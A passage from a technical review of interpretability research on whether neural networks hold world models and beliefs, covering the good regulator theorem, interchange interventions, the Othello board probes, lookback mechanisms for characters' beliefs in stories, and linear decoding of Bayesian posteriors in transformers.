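As a repair, Thobani proposes that an agent must be able to use the model's variables as predictions about variables in the target system, in a way that guides its success at some task. Whether something is a model therefore depends partly on who uses it. The two-door regulator's tally is a model for the regulator, but its log of raw readings could be a model only for someone else, such as an engineer who read it. Thobani also considers requiring that a model be able to run without continuous input from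 its target, but suspects that a weak form of this requirement is enough. The tally meets at least a weak form, because it still guides the regulator's choice after the readings are gone.

The objection is weaker against *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. Wentworth assumes a set of goals rich enough that any two different posteriors require different actions under some goal, which rules out the golfer's constant angle. A regulator with such goals has to use the differences its memory preserves.

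### A diagram that starts in the world

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer criteria that researchers can check by experiment. Their definition has four parts. The world W produces data X through an observation function α. The network computes an internal state Z from the data with a function f₁, and an output from Z with a function f₂. The world model M is a simplified description of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, W is the living room, X is the camera image and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. The internal state contains the model if there are functions φ, from the world to M, and g, from the internal state to M, such that

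φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world.

As in an exact transformation, two routes must lead to the same description, but here both routes start from the world. We can describe the room directly, or let the robot observe it and read the description off the robot's internal state.

Without further limits, the equation is too easy to satisfy, because we could choose any g and define φ as its output. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher has chosen in advance. For g, these might be linear functions or the activity of a single unit, since a very complicated g would have the same weakness as a very powerful probe. For φ, they might be descriptions that a person can readily give when nobody can write the world down mathematically.

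The definition fits a state of the world better than a belief about it. The prize's location does not determine the regulator's posterior, because the same location can produce any pair of readings. If M is the location, the best readout from the tally is right 80% of the time, so the equation holds only approximately, which Li and colleagues allow. If M is the posterior, φ must depend on what the sensors reported, and M then describes the regulator's evidence about the prize.

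Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. One is that the world model must be *learned*, meaning that no comparably simple function can read it off the data directly. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. If a network receives these counts as input, finding geography inside it does not show that it learned the geography. Li and colleagues give a more surprising example from the mathematics of dynamical systems. If a single number is recorded at successive moments from a system with n variables, then under mild conditions any 2n + 1 consecutive records already contain a smooth copy of the whole system. A network trained on the records could therefore appear to have reconstructed the system.

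By this standard, the two-door regulator has not learned its belief. If we write each "left" reading as +1 and each "right" reading as −1, the tally is their sum, and the posterior for "left" is 0.5 plus about 0.22 times the tally, so a linear function of the readings gives the belief before the regulator does anything. The result would change if a third signal indicated whether someone had swapped the sensors' cables, because the belief would then depend on the product of that signal and the readings, which no weighted sum can reproduce.

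A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read it off the output. (The word does not mean here that the model appears suddenly during training.) A network whose task is to measure the sentiment of a text unsurprisingly contains the sentiment in its internal states. Li and colleagues are interested in a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units indicated whether the review was favourable, although the network's task was not to measure sentiment. The regulator's belief is emergent only because the goal varies. If the goal were always the prize door, the action would reveal the belief. With both goals possible, the regulator might open the left door because it is confident that the prize is there or because it is confident that the prize is not there.

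Finally, a world model is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way:

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)),

where h picks out an aspect of the output and φ₂ gives the value that this aspect should have for each state of M. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at one value and the network wrote favourable text. At another value, it wrote unfavourable text. The unit did not determine which characters came next, so the model was causal but incomplete. A *causally complete* model determines the entire output, which may be achievable in a small network that adds numbers but is unlikely in something like ChatGPT.

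The regulator's log shows why the range of states matters in this last equation. In ordinary runs, the log and the tally always agree, so the log predicts the action perfectly and seems to satisfy the equation. The log fails the equation only when someone changes the log or the tally without changing the other. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking the equation on internal states that the data never produce, such as the state created by an interchange intervention on the log alone.

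The definition concerns internal states, so accurate behaviour is not enough to satisfy it. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports a less contrived case, in which Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary motion. The transformer predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but gravitational forces did not appear in its internal representations even after training on 20 billion tokens.

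Whether that network lacks a world model depends on what we put in M. It might represent the shapes of orbits but not the forces behind them. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) sets out a pragmatist view on which we should judge a world model by how useful it is for the system's goals, not by how faithfully it copies reality. On that view, forces are missing only if the network has a task that requires them. The regulator theorems fit this view well, since a minimal memory keeps only the distinctions relevant to some goal. But usefulness cannot fully replace correspondence, because the regulator with worn sensors fails at its task exactly when its belief doesn't match the frequencies behind the doors.

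### Information, use and error

Philosophers have often required that a representation be capable of being wrong, but none of the criteria so far includes this requirement. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes that a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activity could misrepresent the property. Harding turns each condition into a test, using probes to stand in for the ways the rest of the system might read the activity.

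| Condition | Test | Tally | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Can a probe predict the property on new cases? | yes, 0.46 bits about the prize's location | yes, also 0.46 bits |
| Use | If we reduce the information and leave the rest alone, does performance get worse in the expected way? | yes, average reward falls from 0.864 to 0.70 | no change |
| Misrepresentation | If we correct a wrong value, does performance improve in the expected way? | yes, after a miscount | no change |

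To test use, we set the tally to zero in every run. The regulator then always takes the sure 0.7, as we should expect of a regulator that has lost its evidence. The phrase "in the expected way" matters because almost any damage can make performance worse. Harding also requires the intervention to leave other properties nearly unchanged, since the same activity may carry information about several properties.

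A miscount leaves the tally at +2 when the readings were "left, right". If the goal is the prize door, the regulator opens the left door and wins half the time. Correcting the tally to zero makes the regulator take the 0.7 instead. The tally can therefore misrepresent the readings. Whether it misrepresents anything is less clear when the regulator counts correctly but both readings are wrong, which happens in 4% of games. The tally then matches the readings but not the prize's location. Theorists disagree about such cases, and some deny that an internal state misrepresents anything when the error is due to unlucky surroundings.

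Harding tests for properties of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, and deliberately sets aside how internal states come to be about the world beyond it. For an input of two "left" readings, the correct value is the posterior of 0.941, wherever the prize is. Geiger, Harding and Icard apply the three conditions with a similar restriction to the circuit that compares two pairs. The gate B2 represents "these two faces have the same expression", provided its inputs already represent faces. Causal abstraction explains how meaning passes from a system's inputs and outputs to the states in between, but something else must connect those inputs and outputs to the world.

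Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the requirement that error be possible. A map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways serves a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would, so accuracy does not by itself explain success. Similarly, if nobody offers the regulator with worn sensors a sure payoff, it does as well as a regulator with an accurate belief, because both open the door that the readings favour. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, since a map should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. The two-door regulator goes a little way towards meeting this objection, because the same tally guides it under two opposite goals.

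### What a pass at the whole memory shows

The two-door regulator's whole memory must pass the interchange test for the posterior whenever its behaviour is good enough, even if the memory contains nothing but the raw readings. The derivation uses two premises:

1. The readings influence the action only through the memory. If m(x) is the memory that the regulator forms from readings x, its action under goal y is d(m(x), y), for some function d.
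2. The regulator acts optimally under every goal. If b(x) is the posterior P(S|x), and a*(b, y) is the best action for belief b and goal y, then d(m(x), y) = a*(b(x), y) for all readings and goals. For simplicity, each case has a single best action.

Take a base with readings x and goal y, and a source with readings x′. We copy the memory from the source into the base before the goal arrives. By the first premise, the base's readings no longer affect the regulator's action, which is d(m(x′), y). The regulator takes the same action in an ordinary game with readings x′ and goal y, so by the second premise the action is a*(b(x′), y). The high-level model, with its belief set to b(x′) and its goal still y, also gives a*(b(x′), y). The regulator and the high-level model therefore agree for every base and source, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

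For example, suppose the memory stores the two readings in order and the regulator looks up its action in a printed table. The base is "right, right" with the empty door as the goal, and the source is "left, right". After the swap, the memory contains "left, right", and the action in the table is to take 0.7. The belief model sets the belief to 0.5 and also predicts 0.7. The model's predictions match the regulator's actions in the other 31 swaps too, although the regulator never computes a probability.

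An abstraction also needs a map from memory states to posteriors. This map exists because Wentworth proves that, with a rich enough set of goals, an optimal regulator must use different memory states for different posteriors. Several memory states may correspond to the same posterior, as "left, right" and "right, left" do here, but the test does not require minimal storage.

If the goals are not rich enough, IIA can be 100% even when no such map exists. This happens with the three-reading regulator if its memory uses a single state for the posteriors 0.985 and 0.8. Every swap still gives the action that the posterior model predicts, but the memory cannot implement the posterior because it doesn't distinguish those two values.

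The whole memory's passing the test therefore follows from the system's behaviour and the memory's position in it. The swaps could still reveal a second route from the readings to the action, but in many networks we already know there is none. In a simple layered network, every route from input to output passes through each complete layer, so swapping a whole layer is equivalent to swapping the input. The test becomes informative when we swap only part of the internal state, because behaviour does not determine what that part does.

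The prize enters this derivation only through the second premise. The best action depends on the true posterior, so an optimal regulator must act in line with the actual reliability of its sensors. The swaps add nothing to that connection. When the sensors wear out, the second premise fails. The memory then fails the test for the true posterior, under which the regulator would always take the sure payoff, but still passes the test for the outdated one.

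### A posterior or a best guess

In a simpler high-level model, the memory holds only a best guess about the prize door. Suppose the guess is the door that most readings favour, or the left door when they disagree. If the regulator always has to open a door and breaks ties the same way, the best-guess model and the posterior model predict the same action after every swap, so no interchange test on those actions could distinguish them.

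The sure payoff distinguishes the posterior model from the best-guess model. We copy the memory from a run with readings "left, right" into a run with readings "right, right" whose goal is the prize door. The posterior model sets the belief to 0.5 and predicts that the regulator will take the sure 0.7. The best-guess model sets the guess to "left". It has only two memory states, and the better policy in both is to open a door, so it predicts that the regulator will open the left one. The regulator takes the 0.7. When readings are drawn at their natural frequencies, the source's readings disagree in 32% of cases, so IIA is 68% for the best-guess model and 100% for the posterior model.

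A single payoff does not reveal exactly how confident the regulator is, but varying the payoff can, as with Nayebi's lotteries. With worn sensors, the regulator would still turn down a guaranteed 0.9 for a door that hides the prize only 69.2% of the time. Its choices among payoffs therefore measure what it believes, and we can tell whether that belief is correct only by comparing it with the prize's location.

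Neuroscientists use the same device with monkeys. The review *Metacognition in human decision-making* credits Kiani and colleagues with adding a "sure bet" to a standard task in which monkeys watch randomly moving dots and report their overall direction with an eye movement. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* gives the details. A correct answer earns a large drop of juice and a wrong one nothing. On a random half of trials, a third target appears during a delay after the dots have gone, and choosing it guarantees a smaller drop. Like the goal in the two-door game, this offer arrives too late for the monkey to go back to the evidence, so whatever guides the choice must already be in memory.

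In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, two monkeys took a sure reward most often when the motion was weak or brief. They were also more accurate when they declined the sure reward than when it wasn't offered. A monkey that retained only "left" or "right" could not have chosen so well when to decline it. The behaviour is good evidence that the monkeys' internal states include some measure of confidence, but it doesn't show where that measure is located.

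Recordings help narrow down where the brain stores confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that certain neurons in the parietal cortex carry information, shortly before a monkey reports its choice, about whether the choice is correct. Carrying this information would satisfy only the first of Harding's conditions. The experimenters in the suppression study did intervene. They used light to silence neurons in the visual area MT, which temporarily biased both the monkeys' choices and their confidence. But MT supplies evidence about motion, so silencing it could change confidence no matter where the brain stores it.

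### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the link between success and belief. They proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Thobani rejects a notion of model if it is too permissive. Virgo and colleagues instead accept that everything from a detective to a doorstop has a model in their sense, and they distinguish trivial models from substantial ones.

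Their theorem concerns deterministic systems that change in steps. The observer chooses a set G of good combinations of regulator state and environment state. The regulator succeeds if there is a non-empty set R inside G that the combined system never leaves once it has entered. When the regulator is in state x, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

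ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

These beliefs are lists of possible environment states, without probabilities. To be consistent, they must change as a reasoner's would. After each action and sensor reading, the new list must include every state that the old list and the reading leave open. It may also include other states, as if the reasoner had forgotten something. Virgo and colleagues proved that the lists are consistent exactly when the system never leaves R.

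A thermostat, for example, switches its heater on at 20 degrees and off at 22. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off, so the system cycles through four states: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. So we attribute to the thermostat the belief "20 or 21" when it is on and "21 or 22" when it is off. From "20 or 21", a step of heating leads to 21 or 22. If the sensor then reads 22, the thermostat switches off and its belief becomes "21 or 22". The thermostat does not retain the exact reading, but its belief always includes the actual temperature.

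A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must always attribute the same belief to it. Virgo and colleagues consider this a valid but trivial interpretation that we need not take seriously. A detective's states change with each clue, so the beliefs the observer attributes to the detective using the theorem change too. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and they emphasise that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is and which set R to use. The patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, but the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. The observer may also attribute to the agent a model of an environment other than the one it is in.

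The theorem therefore gives correspondence with the world without identifying an internal variable that has a particular causal role. The lists come from observing which states occur together, which requires no intervention on the regulator. They also cannot express the degrees of confidence measured by the sure payoff. Because the two-door regulator's sensors can err, even two matching readings leave both doors possible, so the list of possible doors would be the same whether the posterior was 0.941 or 0.5. The regulator also sometimes loses, so it is not a good regulator in the theorem's sense if the goal is to win every game.

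## What intervention tests have found for board states and beliefs

Researchers have looked for states and beliefs at particular locations inside trained networks, and have changed them to see the effect. Not every attributed belief need have such a location, since an observer can attribute beliefs to a thermostat that are not located anywhere inside it. The research has mainly covered three cases: the board in a network trained on the game Othello, the beliefs of characters in short stories, and posteriors over the hidden states of a random process. All the networks are transformers. A transformer has a vector of activity for each token of its input, and every layer adds something to these vectors. A mechanism called attention lets the vector at one token take in information from earlier tokens.

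### The board in a network trained on Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue transcripts of Othello games with legal moves, using 20 million games of random legal play. The transcripts listed only the squares played, so the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, whose training data left out all games beginning with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised transcripts cannot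 explain the result.

Legal moves depend on the state of the board, and Li and colleagues proposed that the network tracks whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes gave this hypothesis little support. Their lowest error rate was 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% on the network's seventh layer.

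*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a non-linear probe may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network's activity. Results from an untrained network partly address this concern. That network's activity also preserves some information about the moves, but the probe's error rate on it was at least 25.4%. The probe evidently could not compute the board from just any record of the game, though it might still have done the last part of the computation.

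To test whether the network used the board state that the probe had decoded, Li and colleagues chose one square in a game in progress and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. They used gradient descent to adjust the network's activity to make the probe's output match the new board, without changing the weights of either the network or the probe. They edited only the vector at the latest move, but at five successive layers, because the later layers also draw on activity that still reflects the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the new colour persisted only after further edits.

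If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors over 1,000 edits, compared with 2.68 when the unedited network's predictions were scored against the edited board. Each wrong move counts as two errors because it also displaces a legal move, so at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves. On 1,000 other boards, which no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

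### How recoding the variable changed the verdict

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, overturned this conclusion using the same network. They used a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

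| Probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common colour for each square at that point in the game is 61.8% accurate, and a linear probe on an untrained network did worse.

A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Its colour therefore depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. No weighted sum of these two facts can reproduce the colour, but a non-linear probe can combine them. So the probe of Li and colleagues probably did some of the computing itself, though only this last step. The relative coding also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

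The episode supports restricting alignment maps, because the linear probe's failure on colour gave researchers a reason to look for a better variable, which the non-linear probe's success did not. But it also shows that when a linear map fails, the network may still have a linear code for a slightly different variable from the one under test.

With linear directions available, Nanda and colleagues could replace gradient descent with a single addition at each layer:

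x′ = x + α·p,

where x is the activity, p is the probe's direction for the desired state of the square, and α sets the size of the push. To turn a disc of the opponent's into one of the mover's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square. This left an average of 0.10 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 0.12 for the non-linear method and 2.72 without any edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors.

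They also found a direction for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Subtracting it from the activity reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. The result was surprising because knowing which discs were flipped would be most useful to a system that updated its board one move at a time, and an eight-layer transformer cannot carry out sixty such updates in succession.

### How these edits differ from an interchange test

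The Othello edits resemble an interchange test in that the researchers knew from the rules which moves the altered board would allow, and checked the network's output against those moves. This is a stricter test than showing that the board directions have some effect.

The Othello edits push the activity in a direction taken from the probe, by an amount the researcher chooses, rather than replacing the base's value with one from a real run. The result may therefore be a state that no game produces.

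An interchange test could also compare the two codings directly. Suppose the source game has a black disc on a certain square with Black to move, while in the base game White is to move. We copy the activity that is supposed to represent that square from the source game into the base game. If that activity represents colour, the network should then predict White's moves as if the square held a black disc, and if it represents "mine", as if the square held a white disc. The edits already favour "mine", because the same probe directions work on both players' turns, but neither study copied a square's state from one game to another.

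Both studies also changed one square at a time, so they did not test whether the moves affect the prediction only through the internal board state. Nanda and colleagues found a reason to doubt that they do. From about the middle of the game onwards, the network's top predictions were often all legal at an earlier layer than the first one where probes read all 64 squares correctly. The network may then be using a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves when few remain. Yet edits to the board state still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task. Replacing the whole board state at once, while leaving the moves unchanged, would help to show how much of the moves' effect bypasses it.

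The need to edit several layers is a problem for any account that places the board in one internal state. In the original experiment, editing one layer had some effect, but editing several had more. In their 2025 paper on what a world model is, Li and colleagues compare the layers to scratch paper on which the network builds up the board while already using it. On this view, one layer may be enough to read the board but not to control it.

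### Later work on Othello

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. The models learned very similar board features, which the researchers could match across models without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network. The matching is evidence that the networks contain these features, but unlike the edits, it doesn't test whether the networks use them.

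*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the follow-up studies as pointing to a two-step procedure, in which the network first updates its board and then predicts legal moves from it. It reports that a linear board representation appears even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The late-game results fit this account less well, because the network predicts some legal moves before its board is correct, so those predictions cannot all come from a correct board.

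*MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on games played under more than one set of rules. It repeated the vector additions of Nanda and colleagues, but used directions from a probe for one rule set to edit boards under another. In one pair of rule sets, the two probes' directions for the same squares were only moderately similar, yet directions from the other rule set's probe steered the network about as well as those from the matching probe. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction affects something the network uses, but not that it is the network's own direction for the square.

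### Characters' beliefs in stories

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies stories that, unlike a game of Othello, have characters who know different things. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The language model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has not seen it filled. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, answered correctly in 95.2% of cases when the story did not mention who could see whom, and in 92.3% when it did.

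Prakash and colleagues began with an explicit high-level model that gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which records whether it was the first or second of its kind in the story. The answer then comes from two *lookbacks*. In a lookback, one copy of a label stays with the stored item and another goes to where the item may be needed later. Matching the two copies retrieves the item.

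1. In the binding lookback, the ordering IDs of the character and container sit beside the ordering ID of the drink. The question supplies a second copy of the first two IDs. If it asks about Carla and the cup, both are "second", and the match retrieves the drink's ID, which is also "second".
2. In the answer lookback, the drink's ID serves as the label, and matching it retrieves the word "coffee".

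One reason for this roundabout design is that the model reads the story before the question, so it has to keep information it could use to answer any question. The two-door regulator similarly has to store its evidence before it receives its goal.

The researchers tested the model with true interchange interventions, copying the activity at chosen tokens from one story into another. In the most revealing test, the base is the story above with a question about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee". The source has the same question, but in its story Carla and her cup of tea come first and Bob and his bottle of water come second, so the answer is "tea". The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the prompt from the source into the base.

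If this vector already holds the answer, the model should output "tea". If it holds only the ordering ID, which is "first" in the source, the model should retrieve the first drink in the base story and output "beer", which is the answer in neither run. Intervening between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and intervening after layer 56 produced "tea", so the answer lookback occurs between layers 52 and 56.

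The other stages have similar tests. The answers in the table come from the examples that Prakash and colleagues use to illustrate them.

| What the swap should change | Where | Predicted change in the answer | Layers where the model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of characters and containers | their tokens in the story, with the drink tokens held fixed | coffee to beer | 20–34 |
| Ordering IDs stored beside each drink | the drink tokens | coffee to beer | 33–38 |
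| Ordering ID of the answer | last token | coffee to beer | 34–52 |
| The answer itself | last token | coffee to tea | after 56 |
| Whether one character can see the other | the sentence that states this | unknown to coffee | 10–23 |
| Information retrieved because of that sentence | the question and answer tokens | unknown to coffee | after 31 |

Each test used 80 pairs of stories drawn from those the model answered correctly. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100% for the answer itself. For the other stages, Prakash and colleagues plot IIA across the layers and identify the ranges of layers where the predicted answer appears most consistently.

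In a control for the first test in the table, the researchers changed the IDs of the characters and containers without holding the drink tokens fixed, and the answer did not change. The high-level model predicts this, because both copies of each label come from the same source and still match after the swap. A direction that merely pushed the model towards the word "beer" would not produce this result.

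Swapping a whole vector can copy other information along with the variable, so Prakash and colleagues also searched for smaller subspaces. They split the activity at a token into perpendicular directions and trained a mask to select the few whose exchange gave the predicted answer, using 80 examples for training and another 80 for validation. In an earlier version of their paper, 14 of the 8,192 dimensions in each vector were enough for the IDs beside the drinks, 9 and 30 were enough for the two stages at the last token, and the IDs of the characters and containers needed 167. The maps onto these subspaces are linear and the swapped values come from real runs, so the experiments largely meet the restrictions that critics of the test have asked for.

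Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results in tests with whole vectors. So did Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories from BigToM, an existing set of questions about true and false beliefs, where the ID of the answer was present from layer 33 to 51. The high-level model carried over to the BigToM stories, but the subspaces for the same variable differed considerably between the two sets of stories. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary because its stories do not allow all the swaps.

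### Whether the lookback study located a belief

Most of these tests do not distinguish a belief from a fact when the story has no sentence about who can see whom. For example, Carla believes that the cup contains coffee, and it does, so a model that only recorded who had put which drink in which container would give the same answer after the swaps. The first four rows of the table therefore show more about how the network finds the right drink than about how it represents someone's beliefs.

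The visibility tests come closer to isolating belief, because they change what a character could know about a bottle without changing its contents. Suppose Carla cannot see Bob fill the bottle, so the answer to a question about her belief is "unknown". Copying in the activity at the visibility sentence from a story where she can see him changes the answer to the drink in the bottle. Between layers 24 and 31, neither this swap nor a swap at the question tokens works on its own, but swapping both does. Prakash and colleagues take this as evidence of a third lookback, since changing just one copy of a label would prevent a match. They did not establish what it retrieves, but the results of blocking attention to earlier sentences suggested that it was the ordering ID of the character being watched.

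The high-level model has no variable at any of these stages that holds "what Carla believes about the bottle" before the question is asked. The network appears to assemble the answer when the question arrives. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reaches a similar conclusion for several language models with 7 billion or more parameters. The stored value has no tag that marks it as believed or real, and the model separates the two at the question, by selecting which value to retrieve. If that is right, searching for a belief in the activity at the story's tokens could fail even in a model that answers every question about beliefs correctly.

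### Posteriors over hidden states

The beliefs in these stories are also all or nothing. For graded beliefs, researchers have trained transformers on hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can track the posterior over the hidden states. If η is the current posterior, written as a row of probabilities, and the next token is x, the new posterior is

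η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one given state to another while emitting x. Here 1 is a column of ones, so dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on tokens from Mess3, a process with three hidden states. Each sequence of tokens determines a posterior, which is the probability of each hidden state given those tokens. Because the three probabilities sum to one, each posterior can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the posterior from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer, and the predicted points closely reproduced the fractal.

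The fractal pattern emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. As a further control, the researchers shuffled the posteriors among the inputs. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it could not produce the fractal from unrelated activity.

They also used a process in which different posteriors can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. Although the network predicts only one token at a time, it has to distinguish these posteriors to predict well later on, much as a regulator must distinguish states when a future goal requires different actions. The full set of posteriors could be decoded linearly from all the layers combined, but not from any single layer. Distances between the decoded points correlated much more closely with distances between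 the true posteriors (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

All of this evidence comes from decoding. Shai and colleagues state that they did not directly test whether the network uses these representations for Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes how attention could build up the posterior from earlier tokens, a mechanism that such a test could target. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies decoding to text closer to ordinary language, in which a hidden variable with eight states influences what the documents say. A linear map from the trained model's activity gave a noisy version of an ideal observer's posterior. The posterior could not be decoded well from a control model, but that model still guessed the current state better than chance,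 so guessing the state correctly is weak evidence that a network tracks the full posterior.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. In 15 small transformers trained on processes with four hidden states, linear probes recovered the posterior over those states well, with an R² of 0.925 when the tokens were most informative about the state. But probes on untrained networks did about equally well. A record of the last four tokens did as well or better, presumably because recent tokens largely determine the posterior in these processes. A good probe result on such a process may therefore be weak evidence of what the network has learned.

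### Interventions on the decoded posteriors

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran the most direct causal test of the Mess3 result in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using the network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They took every sequence of up to eight tokens and fitted three kinds of linear map to the final-layer activity: ordinary regression; ridge regression, which penalizes large weights; and distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions that give the right output after a swap. They then moved the activity along the directions they had found and compared the network's next-token probabilities with those that the new posterior implies.

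| Map | Error in decoding the posterior | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Intervening with the map that decoded the posterior best had almost no effect on the output. Intervening with the other two changed the output nearly as expected from the posterior, even though they decoded it more than thirty times less accurately.

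The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. If we describe the activity in terms of uncorrelated directions, the weight on each one is

w = c / (v + λ/n),

where c is the direction's covariance with the posterior, v is its variance, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives the first a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 10, although the second hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance had 91.5% of the squared weight in the ordinary probe. A minute nudge along such a direction is enough to change what the probe reports, and far too small to change what the network does.

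Testing the probe on new data would not have revealed the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the sequences, the ordinary probe was still inert, even though it decoded the posterior about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. The three maps differed similarly in Llama-2-7B, where the target was a person's year of birth. One limitation of the ridge result is that they chose λ by trying a range of values and keeping the one that worked best under intervention. They could not have set the strength of the penalty from decoding alone.

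This shows that changing activity along certain directions in the Mess3 network can control its output as if the posterior had changed. It does not show that the network computes with the posterior, because the intervention takes place after the final layer, where the network only converts its activity into token probabilities. In Mess3, the probability of each token is about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the posterior probability of the state that favours it, so the posterior and the prediction can each be calculated from the other. An intervention that sets the prediction directly would therefore get the same score. The two-door regulator has the same problem if we swap its memory only after it has chosen a door under a goal that never varies.

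Abdullah X intervened earlier, in the middle of a sequence, but on a different variable. He sorted each network's activity into four clusters, matched these to the four hidden states, and replaced the activity at the twelfth token with a chosen cluster's average. If this sets the hidden state, the next-token probabilities should match that state's. He measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

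| How informative the tokens are | No intervention | Average for the right state | Average for a wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Less informative | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |

When the tokens revealed very little about the state, the intervention lost this selectivity. Another experiment copied activity from one real run, the donor, into another. Donors from a different cluster changed the output more than donors from the same cluster, but the gap shrank from 0.227 to 0.072 and then to 0.002 as the tokens became less informative.

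We should expect this if the networks hold something like a posterior. When tokens are uninformative, an observer is never confident about the state, so no naturally occurring activity corresponds to certainty, and four clusters summarize the possible beliefs poorly. The remaining mismatch of 0.323 in the best case may have the same cause, since the average of many uncertain beliefs is still uncertain. But the experiment does not test this explanation, because it sets a best guess about the state and never compares the output with what a particular posterior predicts.

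### State, belief and posterior

There is therefore little evidence that networks use the posteriors found inside them. One of the two sets of interventions changed posteriors where they were equivalent to predictions, and the other changed hidden states. The Othello experiments give much stronger evidence of use, but they concern the state of the board and cannot distinguish it from a belief about that state. The moves in a transcript determine the board completely, so an ideal observer's posterior always gives one board a probability of 1. Only the lookback study tested beliefs that could differ from the facts, and these were characters' beliefs, not the network's own estimate of anything uncertain.

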